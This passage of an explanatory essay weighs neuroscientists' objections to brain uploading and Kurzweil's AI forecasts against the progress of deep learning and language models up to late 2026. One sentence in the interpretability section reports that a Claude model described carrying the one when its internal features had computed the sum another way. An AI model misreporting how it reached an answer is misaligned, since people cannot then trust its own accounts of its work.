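Schons expects AI to speed up some steps enormously but doubts that the gains will multiply across the whole process, which has dozens of interdependent steps. Chemistry sets how long it takes to preserve and expand tissue, and experimenters need years of practice to handle it well. AI could still save laboratory time by choosing more informative experiments, so that scientists need fewer, but nobody has measured how many fewer. The zebrafish project illustrates how much physical work is involved. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google needed about five years, more than $10 million and hundreds of attempts to record a single fish's brain and then scan it.

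## Whether the brain is a computer, and whether forecasts depend on it

Faster computers and better brain maps can lead to a machine with a brain's abilities only if a computer can do what a brain does. Several critics deny that it can, usually by saying that the brain is not a computer. They could be denying any of four claims, and the forecasts do not depend on all four.

### Four claims in one phrase

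- **Digital design:** The brain has the layout of an ordinary computer, with a processor, a separate memory and a stored program that it carries out step by step.
- **Information processing:** Signals from the senses carry information about the world, and the brain stores this information and uses it to guide behaviour.
- **Computation:** The brain's activity works out mathematical functions by means of algorithms, which are finite lists of simple steps.
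- **Simulation:** A computer with enough power and the right data could reproduce what the brain does.

Almost everyone in the dispute rejects the idea that the brain is designed like a digital computer. The psychologist Robert Epstein, in *The empty brain* (2016), also denies that it processes information or computes. The theoretical neuroscientist Romain Brette, in *Brains as Computers* (2022), accepts that computers can simulate models of neurons but doubts that brains run algorithms. Miguel Nicolelis and his co-author, the mathematician Ronald Cicurel, deny that computers can simulate the brain.

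The simulation claim can be true even if the other three claims are false. Brette's example is the solar system. The planets obey laws, and astronomers can simulate their motion, but the planets do not follow an algorithm. Supporters of uploading sometimes make a stronger claim than their case needs. Econlib (2012) quotes an argument that minds are literally signal processors, and that engineers know how to reproduce such devices in other materials. This would help their case if true, but meteorologists can simulate a storm without first showing that it processes signals.

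The objection that the brain isn't designed like a digital computer therefore doesn't refute any of the forecasts by itself. An emulation would imitate the brain's real layout, whatever that is. Engineers judge a machine by what it can do, and scientists have explained many organs that are nothing like computers. Kurzweil's 2005 book even listed ways the brain differs from an ordinary computer. For example, the brain works on many things at once, mixes analog and digital signals, and rewires itself.

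### Epstein's empty brain

Epstein, a former editor-in-chief of Psychology Today, wrote that people are born with senses, reflexes and ways of learning, but that they are not born with data, rules, algorithms or memories and never develop them. He cited Kurzweil's 2012 book as a typical example of the mistake of treating the brain as a computer.

Epstein's main evidence is a classroom exercise. He asks a student to draw a dollar bill in as much detail as possible, covers the drawing, tapes a real bill to the board and asks for a second drawing. An intern, Jinny Hyun, made both drawings for the essay. She had seen dollar bills thousands of times, but her drawing from memory was far worse than her copy. Epstein concluded that her brain contained no stored image of the bill.

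The exercise shows only that she had not stored a detailed image. Epstein accepts that seeing dollar bills had changed her brain in a way that later let her picture one. Most neuroscientists would call such a lasting change a stored memory, whether or not it resembles a picture. A computer can also keep a rough description of an image and discard the details.

Epstein's other example is a baseball player catching a fly ball. On the information-processing view, he argues, the player has to estimate the force and angle of the hit, work out the ball's path and use it to guide each movement. In 1995 Michael McBeath and colleagues proposed a simpler method, in which the player runs so that the ball seems to move in a straight line against the background. Epstein calls this "completely free of computations, representations and algorithms". But the player still has to notice when the ball drifts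 off that line and change course, and a robot with a camera could follow the same rule with a short program. McBeath's proposal is evidence only against the elaborate calculation, and a simpler rule would be easier for engineers to copy.

Epstein argues that scientists used bad logic to conclude that the brain processes information. In his account, they reasoned that because computers behave intelligently and process information, anything intelligent must process information. That inference is invalid, but researchers have better grounds for the belief. For example, they can tell where a rat is from the firing of cells in its hippocampus. Nautilus' *Yes, Your Brain Does Process Information* (2016) replied to Epstein that brains seem to process information just as genomes and immune systems do.

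Epstein concluded that nobody will ever download a mind, because the brain contains no "consciousness software". He also gave reasons that do not depend on the comparison with computers. One is that the same concert changes two listeners' brains in different ways, so a memory has no standard form that scientists could look for. This would make memories hard to read, but it is less of a problem for uploading, which would copy a particular brain without having to interpret it.

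He also wrote that a snapshot of all 86 billion neurons would mean nothing outside the body that produced it, and perhaps nothing without the owner's life history. An emulation would need signals from a body and some way to act, so its makers would have to simulate a body too. The objection about life history is weaker, because the past affects what people do now only through traces left in them or their surroundings. Epstein added that the brain has no on-off switch, but memories survive operations that stop the brain's electrical activity.

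If Epstein were right, the stored memories that some neuroscientists search for would not exist, and Kurzweil's plan to extract the brain's methods would be unlikely to work. Machines could still match human abilities, since Epstein accepts that computers can behave intelligently by processing information.

### Cobb's history of metaphors

Matthew Cobb, a zoologist and historian of science at the University of Manchester, makes a more cautious argument. In his 2020 book *The Idea of the Brain*, he describes how scientists have repeatedly compared the brain to the latest technology. Cobb (2021), in *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain*, gives these examples:

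- In the 1630s, René Descartes compared the nerves to the pipes that moved hydraulic statues in Parisian parks. Experimenters later cut nerves open and found no such fluid.
- From the late 1830s, scientists compared nerves to telegraph wires. In 1863 Hermann von Helmholtz used the comparison to argue that all nerves carry the same kind of signal, whose effect depends on what lies at the end of the wire.
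- In 1894 the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal objected that a fixed telegraph network could not change with mental exercise, as a brain can.
- Towards the end of the century, the telephone exchange offered a more flexible comparison, because operators could connect any caller to any other.
- Since the 1950s, the computer has been the dominant comparison.

Cobb thinks such metaphors have both helped and limited scientists. TÜV SÜD's *Genealogy of the brain* makes the same argument and concludes that the brain is not a computer but is "more like a computer than it is like a clock". It warns that people who picture a computer passively receiving data forget that the brain is an active organ in a body, with an evolutionary past.

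This history is a good reason to expect that scientists will eventually prefer another comparison. But it is little evidence about whether a computer can simulate the brain, because computers, unlike the earlier machines, can simulate other machines, including hydraulic statues, telegraphs and telephone exchanges. A computer could probably also simulate the next machine that scientists compare to the brain, though perhaps very slowly.

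Cobb also criticised uploading in a 2020 essay for the Guardian, which Logos Con Carne's *Brains Are Not Computers* (2020) quotes. He called the usual version of the idea "wrong, or at best hopelessly naive". He objected to the belief that a mind is a kind of operating system that someone could move to other hardware. Steven Novella, writing on The NESS, agrees that the mind is not software running on the brain, although he considers the brain an information-processing machine. But whole-brain emulation does not require separating the software from the hardware, because the model would include the cells and synapses themselves. Novella's further objection, that an emulation would at best be a copy and not the same person, would apply whether or not the brain is a computer.

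Cobb's doubts about a single theory of the brain are a stronger objection to Kurzweil's forecast. Parts of the brain evolved at different times to meet different needs, so they may need separate explanations. In that case, scientists could understand one module of the cortex without understanding most of the brain. Cobb expects that applying a theory of neural networks to the human brain will be "the work of centuries", and notes that biologists still cannot explain how the 30 or so neurons in a lobster's stomach work. He did not calculate this estimate, but unlike the metaphors, it bears directly on when the brain will be reverse-engineered.

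In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), Cobb also objected to comparing the brain with artificial neural networks, saying that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". The computational neuroscientists in the article accepted the difference but thought each field could still learn from the other.

### Brette on codes and programs

Brette's criticism is more precise, because he asks what each computing term would mean in a brain. In 2019 he questioned the idea that neurons use a code. If a neuron fires fastest when an animal sees a vertical line, an experimenter who knows this can infer from rapid firing that the line was probably vertical. According to Cobb's summary, researchers first use "code" in a technical sense, to mean a link between a stimulus and a neuron's activity, and then drift into claiming that the activity represents the stimulus.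 But the rest of the animal's brain receives only the spikes and, unlike the experimenter, cannot check them against the line. Jonas and Kording found similarly misleading links between transistors and pixel brightness in the chip they studied.

In his 2022 article, Brette defines a computer as something programmable, and a program as a set of explicit instructions that fully specify the computer's behaviour in advance. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield could call the brain a computer without contradiction, because he believed that a separate mind programs it. Scientists who call the brain a computer but reject a separate mind have to say what the program is and who changes it.

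Synaptic strengths are the obvious candidate for the brain's program, but a program needs fixed machinery to run it, and the brain's machinery changes too. Evolution doesn't write programs, because it selects among random changes without a goal. A cat can't program itself to play chess either, even if someone could in theory rewire its brain to play. In *'The Brain, In Theory,' an excerpt*, from his latest book, Brette asks again who or what would modify the synapses, and argues that neuroscience needs more biology and fewer theories based on computers.

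Brette also denies that everything that follows laws is an algorithm. A computer solves the Hodgkin–Huxley equations in a series of small steps, but a neuron doesn't take those steps. This is an objection to the claim that the brain computes, and it doesn't rule out simulating the brain on a computer.

Brette's criticism matters most for forecasts of understanding the brain. The philosopher Kevin Lande, quoted in SelfAwarePatterns' *The brain is a computer, but what is a computer?* (2019), defends "the brain computes X" as a formula for research, in which scientists fill in the X to get mathematically precise hypotheses they can test. If Brette is right, some of these hypotheses describe procedures that no brain carries out, and neuroscientists may need a new framework before they can explain their data. Kurzweil's date for understanding the brain would then be less likely, though nobody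 can say by how much. Uploading would not be affected in the same way, because it needs accurate equations for neurons but doesn't need neurons to follow algorithms.

Brette (2026), in *Brains beyond computers*, also objects to reverse-engineering. He finds it ironic that cognitive science removed God from the study of the mind but still treats the brain as an artifact that someone made for a purpose. Nicolelis made a similar point in a 2015 interview with the journalist Kathleen Miles, saying that people cannot reverse-engineer something they have not built. But Harvey worked out what the heart does, even though nobody built it. The lack of a designer does make the work harder, because the brain may have no standard modules.

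### The replies of Marcus, Richards and Lillicrap

The psychologist Gary Marcus defended comparing the brain to a computer in a 2015 New York Times article, *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer*. He answered the objection that brains have emotions and computers do not by arguing that even the amygdala transmits signals, combines information and turns inputs into outputs, and "that's pretty much what computers do". He left open whether the brain is digital, analog (working with smoothly varying quantities) or both. His description is hard to dispute because it requires so little, since even a thermostat turns an input into an output.

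In 2022 Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, who work on both neuroscience and AI, argued that the dispute is only about definitions. Outside computer science, most people use "computer" for a man-made device that processes symbols one step at a time, which the brain clearly is not. Computer scientists use the word for any physical machinery that could in theory compute every function that an algorithm can compute. Without the word "every", a thrown ball would count as a computer that calculates its own path. A person with a pencil and paper could carry out any program, given enough time, so by this definition the brain is literally a computer.

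Brette answered that the words "in theory" hide the difficulty. Someone could in theory assemble a large pile of electronic components into a circuit for any computable function, but the pile is not a computer until something assembles it according to instructions. This is a good reply to the argument that the brain is a computer because networks of neurons could form any circuit. It is less effective against the pencil-and-paper example, and Brette accepts that an educated person can act as a computer in that sense, though a cat or a young child cannot. The neuroscientist Alex Gomez-Marin (2022) also objected, in *Metaphors We Live By*, to dismissing the dispute as mere semantics.

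Richards and Lillicrap's argument settles much of the dispute over whether to call the brain a computer, but it does not settle the forecasts. They show that a person can do whatever a computer can, only more slowly. Uploading requires the reverse, that a computer can do whatever a brain can. They set simulation aside because, as they rightly say, being able to simulate a thing does not make that thing a computer. But uploading depends on simulation, and no definition of "computer" can establish whether a brain can be simulated.

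### Nicolelis on what cannot be computed

Nicolelis told a scientific meeting in Boston in 2013 that "the brain is not computable and no engineering can reproduce it". He and Cicurel set out the case in their 2015 book *The Relativistic Brain*. Pacífico and Dantas (2023), who reviewed the book for a Brazilian medical journal, describe Cicurel as a founder of Blue Brain.

The book's subtitle states that a Turing machine cannot simulate the brain. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols according to fixed rules and never runs out of time or memory. It can calculate anything a digital computer can. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that it cannot solve some well-defined problems. For example, no program can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop.

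Social Democracy for the 21st Century's *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel on the Human Mind* (2016) summarises the book's argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Some information is pure pattern without meaning. Other information, which the book names after the logician Kurt Gödel, can carry meaning.
2. Turing machines can handle only the patterns, while brains can handle meaning too.
3. Neurons fire spikes in a roughly digital way, but large groups of neurons and nerve fibres also create electromagnetic fields. These fields process information in analog form, act back on the neurons and give rise to consciousness.
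4. What the fields do is not computable, and nobody can extract the information from the tissue that holds it.
5. A digital computer can therefore never reproduce a human mind or become conscious.

The argument fails at the fourth step unless Nicolelis and Cicurel can show that these fields differ from the electromagnetic fields engineers routinely simulate when they design aerials. If fields turn out to matter in the brain, a simulation will have to include them, which will take more computing power but is not impossible in principle. According to Singularity Weblog's *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel*, the two men offered 23 predictions as tests of their theory. One is that bundles of nerve fibres stop working as "biological coils" in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. Confirming this would support a role for the fields, but would not show that they do anything a computer cannot calculate.

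Nicolelis gave Miles a different argument, about the Church–Turing thesis, the thesis that a Turing machine can compute anything a person can compute by following a mechanical procedure. He said it was never meant to apply to the natural world, and he was right that it does not prove the brain computable. But he then described non-computable functions as ones "that cannot be solved analytically", which confuses being non-computable with having no formula for the solution. Mathematicians have no simple general formula for the paths of three bodies that attract one another by gravity, yet computers calculate such paths step by step.

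### Simulating a continuous system

The standard answer to the argument from analog signals is that a digital computer can approximate a smoothly varying quantity as closely as anyone needs. Suppose *V* is a neuron's voltage and *f(V)* is the rate at which it is changing. The computer advances the voltage in short steps of length Δt:

**new *V* ≈ old *V* + Δt × *f(V)***

Halving the step roughly halves the error over a fixed period, or cuts it to about a sixteenth with a common form of the Runge–Kutta method, which Brette mentions. Greater accuracy requires more computing, but accuracy has no fixed limit.

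A brain also cannot use unlimited accuracy, because the ion channels in its neurons open and close at random and make the voltage fluctuate. These fluctuations would hide any smaller differences in voltage. If the voltage varies over a range of 100 millivolts and the random fluctuations are about 0.1 millivolts, a neuron has roughly 1,000 distinguishable voltage levels, and a computer can store which level it is at in ten bits.

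Nicolelis also compared the brain to the weather and the stock market, which nobody can predict reliably. Small errors grow in such systems. If an error doubles every *T* seconds, halving the initial error extends a correct prediction by only *T* seconds. This limit on prediction does not rule out simulation, since a weather model still produces realistic storms long after its forecasts have stopped matching the real ones. Nicolelis told Miles that nobody could predict what he would search for online the next day. An emulation of him would only have to search for the kinds of things he does, not predict his actual searches.

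The standard answer is not a proof, because some equations have solutions that no program can calculate, even from computable starting conditions. In 1981 two mathematicians described a wave with this property. But its starting conditions were specially constructed and unusually jagged, and nobody has found anything similar in a brain. Nicolelis could still be right, but he has given little reason to think so.

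### What non-computability would rule out

If he were right, and the non-computable process affected memory or behaviour, nobody could ever upload a person to a digital computer, even with better scanners and faster machines. A different kind of device might use the same process, although Nicolelis denies that engineers could build one.

If the brain does something that no program can compute, scientists might still come to understand it. Turing's proof is an example of people understanding something that no program can compute. But scientists could not test a complete explanation of the brain by running it on a computer, as Kurzweil expected them to do with models of brain regions.

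If some brain processes can't be computed, that would prevent machines from matching human abilities only if those abilities depended on such processes. Nicolelis believed they did, and told Miles in 2015 that text composed by a computer would have "no metaphors, no second meanings and so no irony". Language models now write all three, so a digital computer can produce them whatever process the brain uses.

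## Whether deep learning made the objections obsolete

Language models came out of deep learning, and their developers did not wait for neuroscientists to explain the brain. Their success bears on an argument that many readers took from the neuroscientists' objections:

1. To build a machine with human-level abilities, engineers need to know the methods the brain uses.
2. Neuroscientists will not understand those methods soon.
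3. Human-level AI is therefore not near.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Nearly all the evidence from worms, flies and Markram's models concerns the second premise, and most of it supports that premise. But slow neuroscience delays AI only if the first premise is also true.

### Who drew the conclusion

Allen and Greaves based their prediction that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045 on more than their doubts about neuroscience. According to AI Impacts' outline of their case, they also thought engineers were unlikely to create something equivalent to a brain from scratch, because AI research seemed far from the goal, was not improving exponentially and would run into the same complexity brake as neuroscience. AI Impacts found too little support for these claims to evaluate them, and wanted comparable measures of progress in both fields.

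Most of the other critics wrote about narrower subjects. Miller and Hendricks wrote about uploading, and Frégnac and Laurent about a simulation project. Nicolelis did deny that computers would match people, but he did so because he thought the brain does something no program can compute, not because neuroscience was progressing slowly.

Much of what Myers wrote also concerned copying brains. In his second post of 2010, he attacked Kurzweil's claims about understanding and re-creating the brain, and wrote nothing against AI built by other means. In *and everyone gets a robot pony* (2012), he compared believers in the Singularity to 19th-century engineers who planned to improve transport by replacing horses' muscles with hydraulics to make "steam-powered robot horses". In *We’ll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* (2015), he agreed with Miller's essay.

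The joke undercuts the first premise. Engineers replaced the horse with trains and cars, which have no legs, before anyone knew how muscles contract. If copying a brain is as misguided as building a steam-powered horse, the difficulty of copying the brain is no reason to expect AI to be late.

### How far Kurzweil accepted the first premise

Kurzweil gave his critics some reason to think that AI had to wait for neuroscience. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he predicted that in 15 or 20 years computers would use biologically inspired models, which people would devise "largely by understanding how the brain works". In an interview that Econlib (2005) excerpted, he expected scientists to fully understand the brain's methods before machines matched people at tasks people still did better, such as recognising patterns.

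Kurzweil described the brain as one source of help among others. He told an interviewer that understanding it would "expand the toolkit" of AI techniques. In the 2011 reply that Overcoming Bias quotes, he was looking for methods that could "accelerate work in AI". His 1999 book had also allowed for networks that learned by reading. He therefore did not need to claim that AI is impossible without the brain's methods. He relied on the weaker claim that studying the brain would deliver the software by 2029, and his critics could attack that date by showing that neuroscience was moving too slowly.

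### The same date for different reasons

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps his 2029 forecast but explains progress in AI quite differently. He describes two approaches he learned about in the 1960s from Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field. In the symbolic approach, people write down the rules an expert would follow. MYCIN, a 1970s program, diagnosed infections this way and did at least as well as the doctors in a 1979 evaluation. In the connectionist approach, a network of simple units learns from examples by adjusting its own connections. Deep learning is the modern form of this approach.

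Kurzweil thinks the symbolic approach hit a "complexity ceiling" because each rule that corrected one mistake tended to cause others. A program with *n* rules has 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of rules that might go wrong together, which is 1,023 for ten rules and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred. A trained network avoids the problem because nobody has to write the rules. Kurzweil says the connectionist approach "allows you to solve problems without understanding them".

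With that sentence he gives up the main reason for reverse-engineering the brain first. It is also a better answer to Allen and Greaves than his 2011 reply. The complexity brake slows people who must understand each new detail before they can go on, but a network can learn patterns its makers never identify.

Kurzweil thinks connectionism took so long to succeed mainly because of hardware. He recalls that in 1964 Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early network called the perceptron, told him that adding layers would overcome its weaknesses. Rosenblatt died in 1971 without testing the idea. Between 1969 and 2016, by Kurzweil's calculation, the computing power a dollar buys grew about 2.8 billion times, and networks with a hundred layers became practical. He compares the early connectionists to Leonardo da Vinci, who designed flying machines before anyone had materials light and strong enough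 to build them.

This account supports the hardware half of his original forecast more than the half about brain scanning. But hardware improved more slowly than he had assumed. He writes that a dollar now buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as when his 2005 book appeared. That is between 13 and 14 doublings in about 18 years, whereas doubling every year would have multiplied computing power per dollar by about 260,000. Developers made up much of the difference by spending far more money.

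Kurzweil still writes that deep learning is "re-creating the powers of the neocortex", and he explains the success of layered networks partly by comparing them with the cortex. But a machine can have the cortex's powers without working the same way. Even if a machine meets the 2029 forecast, his 2005 account of how engineers would get there will have been largely wrong.

He can fairly say that expert opinion has moved towards him. A 2018 survey of AI researchers put human-level machines at around 2060. By May 2022, the typical estimate on the forecasting website Metaculus had fallen from the 2040s or 2050s to 2029. These changes followed progress in language models, and no discovery about the brain prompted them.

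### What deep learning took from neuroscience

Someone could still defend the first premise by arguing that deep learning is itself borrowed from the brain. The field did begin that way. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons as switches that either fire or do not, and showed that networks of them could carry out logic. Their paper was the only one that John von Neumann cited in his 1945 design for the modern computer, according to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that the brain learns by strengthening the connections it uses. Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 learned by adjusting numbers that represented such connections.

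Computer vision researchers borrowed a more specific idea from neuroscience. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from cells in the visual cortex of cats and found that some respond to lines at particular angles and others to more complex patterns. Convolutional networks, which recognise objects in pictures, have a similar arrangement. Their first layers detect edges by applying the same small set of connection strengths at every position in the picture, and later layers combine the edges into shapes such as ears and faces.

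An essay in The Transmitter also credits neuroscience with several smaller contributions to deep learning. One is dropout, in which engineers switch off random units during training so that the network doesn't depend too much on any one of them. The essay traces dropout to the way real synapses sometimes fail to pass on a signal. Some of these parallels may be looser than they look, since the inventors' own 2014 paper compares dropout to sexual reproduction, which breaks up sets of genes that work only together.

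Reward learning, usually called reinforcement learning, owes more to psychologists who studied how animals learn than to anyone who studied neurons. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, two computer scientists, developed much of it in the 1980s. In a common version, the program estimates how much reward it can expect from each situation and corrects the estimate by its surprise:

**surprise = reward + γ × value of new situation − value of old situation**

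Here γ is a number just below one that makes later rewards count for less. In 1997 neuroscientists showed that dopamine-releasing cells in monkeys' brains follow much the same pattern, firing more when a reward is better than the animal expected and less when it is worse. Computer scientists had the theory first, and neuroscientists used it to explain their recordings.

### What it did not take

Networks with many layers need a way to find out which of their connections caused a mistake. The standard method is backpropagation, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues made popular in 1986, and which Quanta Magazine describes as not directly based in neuroscience. If *E* is the size of the network's error and *w* is the strength of one connection, the method calculates how much *E* would change if *w* changed slightly. It then adjusts *w* to reduce the error:

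**new *w* = old *w* − η × ∂*E*/∂*w***

The step size, η, is a small number. The calculation starts at the output and works backwards one layer at a time, so a computer can correct billions of connections with about three times the work of running the network.

Backpropagation, the standard method for training deep networks, corrects each connection by an amount that depends on the strengths of other connections further on. Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA and later turned to neuroscience, objected in 1989 that real neurons have no obvious way to receive information about those strengths. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues found that artificial networks can still learn some tasks if fixed random connections carry the error signals backwards. The brain might therefore use a rough relative of backpropagation, but nobody has established whether it does, and engineers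 used the method for decades without knowing.

The transformer, introduced in 2017 and now the basis of most language models, took AI further from the brain. Until then, researchers had expected recurrent networks to be the way forward for language. In these networks, as in the brain, activity loops back and preserves a trace of what came before. A transformer has no such loops. It receives all the earlier words at once, with a label on each to mark its position, and calculates how relevant they are to one another. If *x* and *y* are lists of numbers that represent two words, the score is

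**relevance = (*Q* × *x*) · (*K* × *y*)**

where *Q* and *K* are tables of numbers that the network learns in training, and the dot means multiplying the two results item by item and adding up the products. The network then draws more information from words with higher scores.

Most artificial networks multiply activity by fixed connection strengths, roughly as synapses do. A transformer also multiplies one set of activities by another, which an essay in The Transmitter describes as an awkward operation for neurons. Transformers also have no internal sense of time. According to the essay, ChatGPT could not wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada unless it ran a separate program.

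Given this history, one premise of the three-step argument is false on either reading of "the brain's methods". If the phrase means an account of how people reason, remember and use language, the first premise is false, because engineers built systems that do these things without such an account. If it means a few general ideas, such as learning by changing connections, the first premise may be true, but the second is false because scientists had those ideas by the 1960s.

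### The bitter lesson

In a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton made a general argument against building knowledge of the mind into AI programs. He looked back over 70 years of AI research and found that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had built their own understanding of the task into their programs. This helped at first and satisfied them personally, but simpler programs that used more computing power for search or learning eventually overtook theirs.

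Sutton called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex". Myers and Allen would have agreed, but Sutton drew the opposite conclusion about AI. He argued that if minds are too complicated for people to describe, developers should build programs that can learn the complexity for themselves instead of trying to describe it.

The essay summarizes selected cases and is not a controlled test. Convolutional networks are a partial exception to its argument, because their structure builds in a fact about vision, that an edge is an edge wherever it appears. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google compared them with transformers that lacked most of this structure. The transformers did worse after training on about a million pictures but better after training on 300 million. Built-in knowledge about vision therefore substituted for data, and developers with enough data could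 do without it.

Seol (2026), an independent researcher, argues in *The Giant Hippocampus* that using transformers for text, pictures and sound alike is a structural error, because areas of the cortex differ in their layers and cells. Seol thinks the design spread because it suited the graphics chips that developers already had. Seol may be right about the history, but the argument shows only that AI and the cortex are organised differently. To show that this is an error, Seol would need evidence that a more varied design does better with the same data and computing power.

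Kurzweil gives an example of how the three-step argument can mislead even an expert. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, a founder of computational neuroscience, said that describing the content of a picture would be among the hardest things for a machine to do. He thought it would require "another cycle of basic research" and take at least two decades. In November 2014 Google presented a program that could describe the content of pictures.

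### What AI can do in December 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that many of the best mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's language model, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. On 21 November, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

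The same day, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, most of them in software, and METR finds that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

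This is the kind of measurement that AI Impacts had asked for, and it contradicts Allen and Greaves's claim that AI research was not improving exponentially. Neuroscience did not speed up comparably over the same period. The number of neurons that experimenters can record at once has doubled about every 7.4 years, about 25 times more slowly than the AI measure. The two quantities are too different for the ratio to mean much by itself, but it shows that AI did not have to advance at the same pace as neuroscience.

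So the conclusion of the three-step argument is wrong for mathematics, programming and much other desk work. It may still hold for abilities that METR's tasks and mathematical proofs do not test.

### Networks that their makers cannot explain

The success of deep learning supports another of the neuroscientists' objections. Linden argued that collecting data about a brain is not the same as understanding it, and Jonas and Kording showed the same for a simple chip. Language models are a much larger example. Their developers can read every connection strength, record every unit's activity and repeat any experiment exactly, but can explain only a little of how the models reach their answers.

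An essay in The Transmitter suggests that neuroscientists have been slow to learn from this. A complete list of ChatGPT's connections did not give researchers a quick or deep understanding of how it works, so a complete connectome may not give them one of the brain. The essay proposes that scientists reconsider what it would mean to understand something so complex. Kurzweil, too, now warns that neural networks can be "black boxes", and he is unsure how well methods for explaining them will work as the networks grow.

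Researchers have made some progress in explaining how language models work. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traced how a version of Claude produced particular answers. When it added 36 and 59, one set of internal features estimated the total while another computed the last digit, and the model combined the two. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The researchers confirmed parts of their explanations by changing the features and observing the effect, but they reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

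Interpretability researchers have had better results with language models than neuroscientists had with the video-game chip, perhaps because the interpretability methods were developed for this kind of network. They also had advantages that no neuroscientist has, including complete recordings and a subject that never tires or changes. If explaining a quarter of a language model's answers is an achievement under those conditions, Kurzweil's expectation that every brain region would be understood in detail by the late 2020s looks even less realistic than it did to his critics.

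### Animals, data and energy

Some neuroscientists accept that AI has come far without them but think it will need them for its next advances. The best-known statement of this view is *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), by Anthony Zador and 26 co-authors. The co-authors included Sejnowski, Kording and Lillicrap, as well as the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. The paper argued that AI had concentrated on abilities that are unusual or recent in evolution, such as language and chess, and lacked the older skills that all animals use to move through an unpredictable world and act on it.

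Zador's group proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to behave as well as the real one. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. The group expected machines with these skills to be much closer to human intelligence, because language and reasoning evolved late and built on perception and movement, which had been evolving for hundreds of millions of years.

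AI has not acquired abilities in the order that evolution did. Language models can solve difficult mathematical problems although they have never moved a limb, so evolution's order is no guide to which abilities engineers will achieve first. The group's list of missing skills has held up better. In 2024, engineers at ETH Zurich published results from a four-legged robot they had trained in simulation to climb and leap over obstacles. These skills are a small part of what a squirrel does in a day, and the engineers achieved them through reinforcement learning, without new discoveries about squirrels.

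Zador's group also stressed efficiency. Training GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours of electricity. A brain that runs on 20 watts uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years, roughly a three-hundredth as much. The gap in data is wider. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to the organisers of BabyLM, a contest to train language models on about that much text. Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than 100,000 times as much.

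Neither comparison is entirely fair. The IBM researcher Leo Kozachkov told Quanta Magazine that nobody has settled whether to count hundreds of millions of years of evolution as part of a brain's training. Developers can also train a model once and run any number of copies, while every person has to learn from the beginning. Still, the brain proves that a physical system can learn language from far less text. If developers run short of data or electricity, they will have a strong reason to find out how the brain does it. As of 2026, these limits have made AI expensive but have not stopped it from improving.

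### Byrnes on the brain's learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks the brain's methods could still produce a sudden advance. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he divides the brain into two systems. The first starts with no useful knowledge and learns from experience. It includes the cortex and the cerebellum and makes up about 96 percent of the brain's volume. The second, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, is largely innate and supplies drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity, which steer the learning.

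If Byrnes is right, engineers would need only the learning algorithm and a few of the drives, without having to explain an adult brain. He compares this to knowing how to train a neural network, which is far easier than explaining what every unit does after training. His argument challenges the second premise directly, because neuroscientists could be only a few discoveries from understanding the part of the brain that matters for AI even if they are centuries from understanding all of it.

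In a 2025 essay, *Foom & Doom*, Byrnes went further and argued that language models will not lead to machines much more capable than people. He thinks they depend too heavily on imitating human writing, whereas human societies invented language, science and industry with no examples to copy. He expects a later kind of AI, with a learning algorithm closer to the brain's, to overtake language models quickly and with much less computing power.

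Nobody has found such an algorithm, so the prediction about it is untested. Zador's work on the genome gives some reason to doubt the division into two systems, because the rules for wiring the brain may build a good deal of structure into the cortex before birth. Byrnes can reply that a colt that walks within hours of birth mostly uses its brainstem and spinal cord. The evidence against his view of language models is stronger. Claude's part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis went well beyond imitation, since nobody had written such a proof for it to copy. If there is a limit to what language models can do, it is above a level that most sceptics would once have considered out of reach.

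Sutton himself shares some of Byrnes's doubts. He thinks someone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. In September 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models learn from what people say and not from the consequences of the models' own actions. But developers already train language models partly by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct proofs and working programs, so his distinction fits the newest systems less well than early ones.

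### A proof that human-like AI is intractable

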